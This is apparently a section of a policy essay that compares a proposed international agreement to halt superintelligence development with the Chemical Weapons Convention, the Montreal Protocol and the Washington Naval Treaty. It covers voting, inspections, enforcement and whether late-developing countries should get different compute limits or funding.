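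Rivalry between the United States and China would prevent some abuses. For example, China would be unlikely to approve an exception that helped only American companies. But third countries could not rely on that rivalry to protect them where American and Chinese interests coincide, as they would if both wanted to stop India from becoming a competitor. The promise to enlarge the council does not solve this problem, because both founding members would have to agree to each new member.

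Defenders of the plan can reply that a country without frontier AI has no say over American and Chinese development today, and that under the agreement it would at least have a promise that both had stopped. That is a good reason for such a country to sign, especially if it fears superintelligence, but it does not make the treaty equal in the way the CWC is.

### Whose inspectors, whose intelligence

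The agreement would also rely on the two countries to detect cheating. Both would want this because, as Wagman (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint makes sense for either of them only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible. She aims instead to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both sides prefer to comply.

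Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both of them, unfiltered, everything it received or produced, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Other parties would have no such right. If a French company wanted permission for a medium-sized training run, information about its plans would go to the US and Chinese governments, whose companies are its strongest competitors.

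The draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would instead have its international agency keep information about training runs to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform every party. Under the draft, the agency could also post inspectors at a declared chip site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and heat, and rerun some of the site's declared work on the agency's own machines to see whether the results matched.

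All parties to the MIRI agreement could watch one another with satellites, intercepted signals and other national means, and all would promise not to hide from such surveillance. Scher and colleagues take this language from arms control treaties such as the 1972 missile defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, both of which had spy satellites. Under the MIRI agreement, Kenya would have the same right to watch other parties as the United States, but very few means of doing so. Scher and colleagues reply that giving an international body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented, and that governments able to watch for superintelligence will want to do so anyway.

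Inspections would cover people as well as chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's own government could sit in. The technical body might keep track of where these researchers work. The two countries could also place auditors inside risky organisations, such as former AI laboratories. In the website draft, the international agency's staff would conduct the interviews and audits instead, and a professor in Nairobi or São Paulo might find that easier to accept.

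Whistleblowers could make up for some of the difference in states' intelligence capabilities, because even a country without satellites can offer asylum to an engineer with evidence. Both drafts protect people who report violations, cancel any contract that would silence them, and require parties to offer them and their families asylum.

The MIRI rules on challenge inspections favour the leading countries far more than the CWC's do. Any party could request an inspection, but both the United States and China would have to approve it, so either could veto inspections of its own sites or an ally's. The accused country would also have to approve the members of the inspection team. Scher and colleagues present this mechanism as modelled on the CWC's, but under the CWC a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

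### From a question to an air strike

A party that suspected a violation would first ask the other government for an explanation. That government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the ten days the CWC allows. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could intervene. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the agreement calls "protective actions".

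Protective actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments would use them only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents from efforts to stop nuclear programmes, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

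The draft requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the threat of superintelligence as a pretext to overthrow a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate against an attack that meets these requirements. The rules would apply to attacks on members and non-members alike, so a country could not escape them by refusing to join. Under the website draft, a country that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

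The agreement lets any party take protective action without the council's prior permission, but only a few countries could destroy a guarded data centre abroad, and hardly any would dare to attack one in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. The council would review each attack afterwards. If it can condemn an attack only by consensus, the United States and China could each block any finding against their own strikes. Neither could be found in violation of the training limits without its own agreement. Their main reason to comply would be fear of each other, and other countries would have to fear both of them.

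Scher and colleagues defend the threat of force as necessary for deterrence. They argue that a government that thinks superintelligence would make it powerful might not stop for anything less. They also think an explicit rule is safer than an unspoken one because it can set limits. This is a serious argument if one secret project really could kill everybody. The CWC can withstand a member cheating for eleven years, as Syria did, but a ban on superintelligence could not. Stronger penalties, however, make it more important who decides when to use them. A country that could accept having no say over a loss of voting rights might well refuse to accept having no say over an air strike.

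### What a larger council would change

The website draft sketches an AI treaty with a structure closer to that of the CWC. Each party would have one vote in a yearly conference. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have permanent seats on a 15-member council, but no vetoes. The conference would elect the other ten members, with fair representation of the regions.

| | CWC | MIRI agreement | Website draft |
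|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 elected members | The United States and China at first | Five permanent and ten elected members |
| When a challenge inspection goes ahead | Unless 31 of the 41 vote to stop it | If every council member agrees | If eight of the 15 agree |
| Who pays | All members, on the UN scale | The council's members | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's |
| Who can amend the treaty | The members, if none votes against | The council | The parties, if none votes against |

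Most countries would gain from the larger council. They could vote on training limits, demand an inspection with a real chance of getting it, and send their laboratories' plans to an international agency without sharing them with foreign governments. In exchange, they would pay dues. The United States and China would lose control, but each would gain a way to get inspectors into the other's sites even if the other objects.

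An AI treaty needs a shorter inspection deadline than the CWC's, but this is a weaker argument for a two-member council than it first appears. In the 24 hours that the MIRI agreement allows for giving inspectors access, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, just under the cap. In the CWC's 108 hours they could perform 3.9 × 10²⁴, nearly four times the cap. A large council can meet the shorter deadline if inspections go ahead by default, as they do under the CWC, whose 41 council members have only 12 hours to object. Two members who must both agree could take much longer, because a government that wanted to delay could withhold its answer.

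A larger council might also be more willing to relax the limits. In the website draft, ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting can change the training thresholds, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap. Two-thirds of the council could authorise a training run above the cap, so the ten elected members could do so even if all five permanent members objected. If one unsafe run could be fatal, this is a real danger, and the consensus rule that Scher and colleagues prefer would be better at preventing it.

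Their argument from consent is the strongest, and American history supports it. The United States gave itself a way to refuse chemical inspections and rejected biological ones. AI matters much more to its economy and armed forces than nerve gas did, so it would probably not let eight other countries send inspectors into its data centres. If it refused to join a CWC-style council, other countries would have more votes in a treaty that did not bind the largest developer.

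A treaty could use different voting rules for different decisions. Raising the cap or granting an exception could require a large majority that included both the United States and China, while challenge inspections could go ahead unless three-quarters of a broad council objected. The two countries could each veto any loosening of the restrictions, which late developers might resent if they wanted a higher cap. But neither could block an inspection of its own sites by itself or change the treaty without support from other members. Both have already accepted this inspection rule for chemical weapons, although the United States later passed a law that would let it refuse an inspection.

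## Different obligations for late developers as a route to equal results

Fairer inspections and votes would still leave most of the world's AI chips in the United States. Identical duties tend to preserve such differences between countries, so negotiators who want equal results may have to ask more of some parties than of others.

Diplomats accepted this idea long ago outside arms control. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives its parties "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows developing countries longer deadlines and looser limits. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) cites climate and trade agreements as precedents for AI duties that vary with a country's level of development. That proposal covers AI governance in general, though, and special terms are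 harder to fit into a ban, which is meant to bind everyone equally.

### Ten extra years to give up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, mostly in rich countries. The treaty requires every party to phase out these chemicals but gives some parties longer to do it.

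The UN Environment Programme's current text of *Article 5* sets out which countries get the extra time. A developing country qualified if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year when it joined, or at any time afterwards until 1 January 1999. It could then delay the cuts for ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", but could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay. Its cuts then started from its average use in 1995–97, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, which limited what it could gain by using more while it waited.

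India and China stayed out at first. They had about two billion people between them, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world had been using. The richer parties therefore had reason to pay them to join. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The two countries also had reason to join because an article of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) controls trade with non-parties.

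The Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals, such as refitting a refrigerator factory, and has spent more than $4 billion. Richer parties must contribute to it, and developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. Under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. If these fall short, a developing country can report that it is unable to comply, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings until they have met to consider the matter.

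Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Atmospheric measurements later revealed illegal production, partly in eastern China, but emissions soon fell again. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

Special terms for late developers only partly explain the success of the CFC phase-out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits clear scientific agreement about the danger and available substitutes. Experts currently disagree about the danger of AI, and nothing replaces a frontier model as easily as new coolants replaced CFCs.

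### A ranking of navies

The Washington Naval Treaty also gave its parties unequal terms, but set no date for them to become equal. It limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). In the long run, the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3, and the treaty applied the same ratio to their aircraft carriers. These three had to scrap their surplus capital ships within 18 months, and no party could start building a new one for ten years, with a few exceptions.

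Japan got a better deal than the ratio suggests. It began the talks with 55% of America's capital ships and only 18% of America's national income, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The treaty allowed it 60%, far more than it could have maintained in an arms race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limiting the American fleet would make that fleet less of a threat. The United States also promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines any further, which would have made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

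Many Japanese officers still resented the treaty. Katō's naval aide, Katō Kanji, had wanted 70%. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the leading navies, and that December it gave the two years' notice that ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and its government was preparing for more conquests, so a better ratio might not have saved the treaty. But the ratio gave Japanese opponents of arms control an easy grievance, because it ranked their country third in writing.

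Finke considers the naval treaty a relative success and a useful precedent for AI, because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. The treaty also shows how limiting one thing can shift competition to another. It capped the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build more of them. Countries with a fixed quota of chips would similarly put more effort into better training methods.

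### The same terms for AI

The two treaties suggest four kinds of special terms for an AI limit.

| Special term | Precedent | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Later start date | Montreal's ten-year delay | Late developers register chips or seek approval for training runs some years after the leaders |
| Lower ceiling for incumbents | Montreal's earlier cuts for rich countries | Leaders may train up to 10²³ FLOP and everyone else up to 10²⁴ |
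| National shares | Washington's tonnage limits | Each country may run a fixed share of the world's monitored chips |
| Payments or reserved computing time | The Multilateral Fund | Leaders pay into a fund, or set aside part of their data centres for other countries |

National shares would be the most contentious, because the formula determines how much each country gets. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Suppose a treaty allows the world a fixed pool of one million H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The United States has about 350 million people, China about 1.41 billion and the world about 8.3 billion, so the pool divides as follows.

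| | Chips by present share | Chips by population | Present chips per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 720,000 | 42,000 | 2,060 |
| China | 100,000 | 170,000 | 71 |
| Everyone else | 180,000 | 788,000 | 28 |

Allocating chips by present share would lock in the American lead, while allocating them by population would take away 94% of America's chips, which no American government would accept. A compromise modelled on the interwar naval treaties might leave everyone else with 180,000 chips and split the rest 5:3 between the two leaders, giving the United States 512,500 and China 307,500. But Japan already had 55% of America's capital ships when it was allowed 60%, while China has about 14% of America's computing power. The United States would have to scrap 29% of its chips so that China could triple its own.

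A gentler method would leave existing chips in place and allocate only their replacements by population. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the American share would fall by nearly 14 percentage points a year and reach 4% after five years. The United States would not have to scrap working chips, but the final distribution would be the same.

Even the "present share" column is open to dispute over what to count and on what date. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, because so many of its chips are slow. The United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, so its share grows during negotiations. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year and perhaps 1% by 2028, which gives China a reason to want an early date.

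Negotiators would also have to decide which country each chip counts toward. Epoch AI's national figures count chips by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts them by owner and finds that five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI computing power, some of it abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. If an American company rents out chips in Malaysia to a Japanese customer, all three countries might claim the chips, or try to count them against another country's quota.

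Smuggled chips would also complicate quotas based on declared holdings. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. China could raise its legal quota by declaring these chips. The United States would object, but refusing to count them would encourage China to keep them hidden.

Quotas by population would also do little for countries that could not afford to fill them. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites, including some under construction, have capacity equal to 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's deployed total. This implies a world total of roughly 44 million, of which countries other than the United States and China would be entitled to about 35 million. They have about 8 million now, and the other 27 million would cost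 more than $800 billion at 2025 prices. Poorer countries might do better to lease their unused quotas to American companies. Leasing would bring in money and leave the chips where they are.

Reserved computing time would have a similar effect without national quotas. If the United States set aside 5% of its capacity for late developers, they would have the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s running continuously, while a mid-sized state's own national centre might have 1,000. Scher and colleagues would offer such access as an inducement, not an entitlement, so a host government could withdraw it over an unrelated dispute.

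A fund would be simpler. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, so a 1% levy on it would raise $1 billion a year. In five years, the levy would raise about as much as the Multilateral Fund has spent in 35. So far the UN has only studied what a report by its secretary-general calls "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI.

### Why nobody can have a grace period above a dangerous level

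The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer depends on total CFC emissions. A tonne from India did the same harm as a tonne from France, so richer countries could make up for India's extra years by cutting faster. A superintelligence that escaped control would do its damage after a single training run, and restraint elsewhere would not offset it.

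If training above some level endangers everyone, a treaty that let Kenya exceed that level for ten years would endanger Kenyans along with everyone else. The main prohibition therefore cannot start later for Kenya, however strong its claim to fair treatment. Nor could the treaty copy Article 5's protection for countries that do not receive the promised money, because a late developer that never got its reserved computing time could not be allowed to respond by building a dangerous model. The penalty would have to fall on the leading countries, for instance through a lower training limit until they provided the computing time.

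The benefits of a grace period would not be limited to the country that received it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of a supercomputer does not determine who owns it or who can use it, since customers can rent it from abroad. An American company could train in whichever country had the loosest limit, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with looser rules. Any special limit would have to depend on who controlled a training run as well as where the chips were.

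Delaying the monitoring rules for late developers is risky for the same reason, even if the training limit applies to everyone at once, because about a hundred unregistered H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a few months. Late developers could safely have more time for some paperwork, but not for declaring large groups of chips.

Tighter limits on incumbents are safe because they only reduce the amount of training. If incumbents had to stop at 10²³ FLOP and newcomers could go to 10²⁴, the newcomers' tenfold advantage would equal about two years of progress in methods, according to the catch-up formula, and would help them develop their own industries. But incumbents would still have the models they had already trained, so a lower ceiling would need to come with limits on using those models or with access to them for everyone else.

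### How uncertainty narrows the room

Negotiators do not know where the dangerous level is, although all of this assumes that they do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level above which training would be illegal. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI agreement, 10²⁵ in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in separate plans by Aguirre and Miotti, although Miotti's 2023 treaty set it at 10²⁴. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), lists thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, but the lowest is only the level at which Miotti's treaty would begin to regulate.

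How much higher a ceiling late developers can safely be given depends on where danger begins. If training is safe up to 10²⁷ FLOP, leaders could stop at 10²⁵ and newcomers at 10²⁶, and both would be well below the danger. But if anything above 10²⁴ may be dangerous, the same tenfold difference requires holding leaders to 10²³. Negotiators who are unsure which threshold is right will tend to choose the lower one, as Scher and colleagues do. If there is even a 5% chance that danger begins between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, a ceiling of 10²⁵ for late developers exposes the whole world to that risk.

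The room for different limits also shrinks with time. Suppose danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP today and newcomers may train models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP for ten years. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a 10²⁵ run will be as dangerous in 4.2 years as a 10²⁷ run is now, with more than half the grace period left. A ban on research into methods would slow this, but it would slow the newcomers too.

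These limits are weaker for harms other than extinction. The harm from AI-assisted fraud or job losses grows with use, more like the damage from CFCs, and a country with few chips adds little to it. Rules against that kind of harm could therefore include long delays for late developers, unlike a treaty to prevent superintelligence.

### The case for one rule

People who favour a single rule can accept the whole argument for fairness and still oppose special terms. A clear prohibition is easy to explain and enforce. If the MIRI limit applies to everyone, inspectors who find a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP know at once that it is illegal. When ceilings vary, they must first establish which country's limit applies, and a government that wants to protect a company can dispute their answer.

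Governments would also disagree about who counts as a late developer. China has 71 AI chips per million people in the example above, and the world average is 120, so a test based on chips per person would give special terms to the second-strongest AI power. A test based on a country's total number of chips would exclude China but might favour a small, rich state such as Qatar. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol does not define "developing country", and China still has that status under the treaty. At the WTO, countries declare themselves to be developing, and the United States complained for years that China did so.

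Once a treaty divides its parties into classes, they tend to ask for more classes. In 2016 the Montreal parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it to 20% of a baseline by 2045. Article 5 allows others, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India and Pakistan, to start in 2028 and reach 15% by 2047. Hot countries do need more air conditioning, but an AI treaty's timetable would attract similar special pleading. Even a leader in AI such as the United States might argue that if poverty justifies a higher ceiling, its military commitments do too.

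Special terms can also drive away the countries a treaty most needs. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set new emissions limits for the United States but not for developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set limits only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. An AI treaty that limited American companies to a tenth of the training allowed elsewhere would have even less chance in the Senate.

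The CWC avoided most of these quarrels because it put no country in a special class. It allowed extensions, but any possessor that fell behind could ask for one. This is a strong argument against different training ceilings. But the Montreal Protocol had two classes from the start and still eliminated nearly all the chemicals it covered. Its classes caused less resentment than the NPT's because they favoured the weaker countries and because every country eventually had to give up CFCs.

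Giving late developers money and computing time raises fewer of these difficulties, because the prohibition stays the same for every party. Foreign money helped Russia and Albania destroy their chemical weapons in this way, but it was voluntary and the donors could have stopped. A country that gives up the chance to build frontier models would want a firmer commitment, like the Montreal Protocol's compulsory contributions, and would then have to negotiate with the other parties over which countries are poor enough to receive them.
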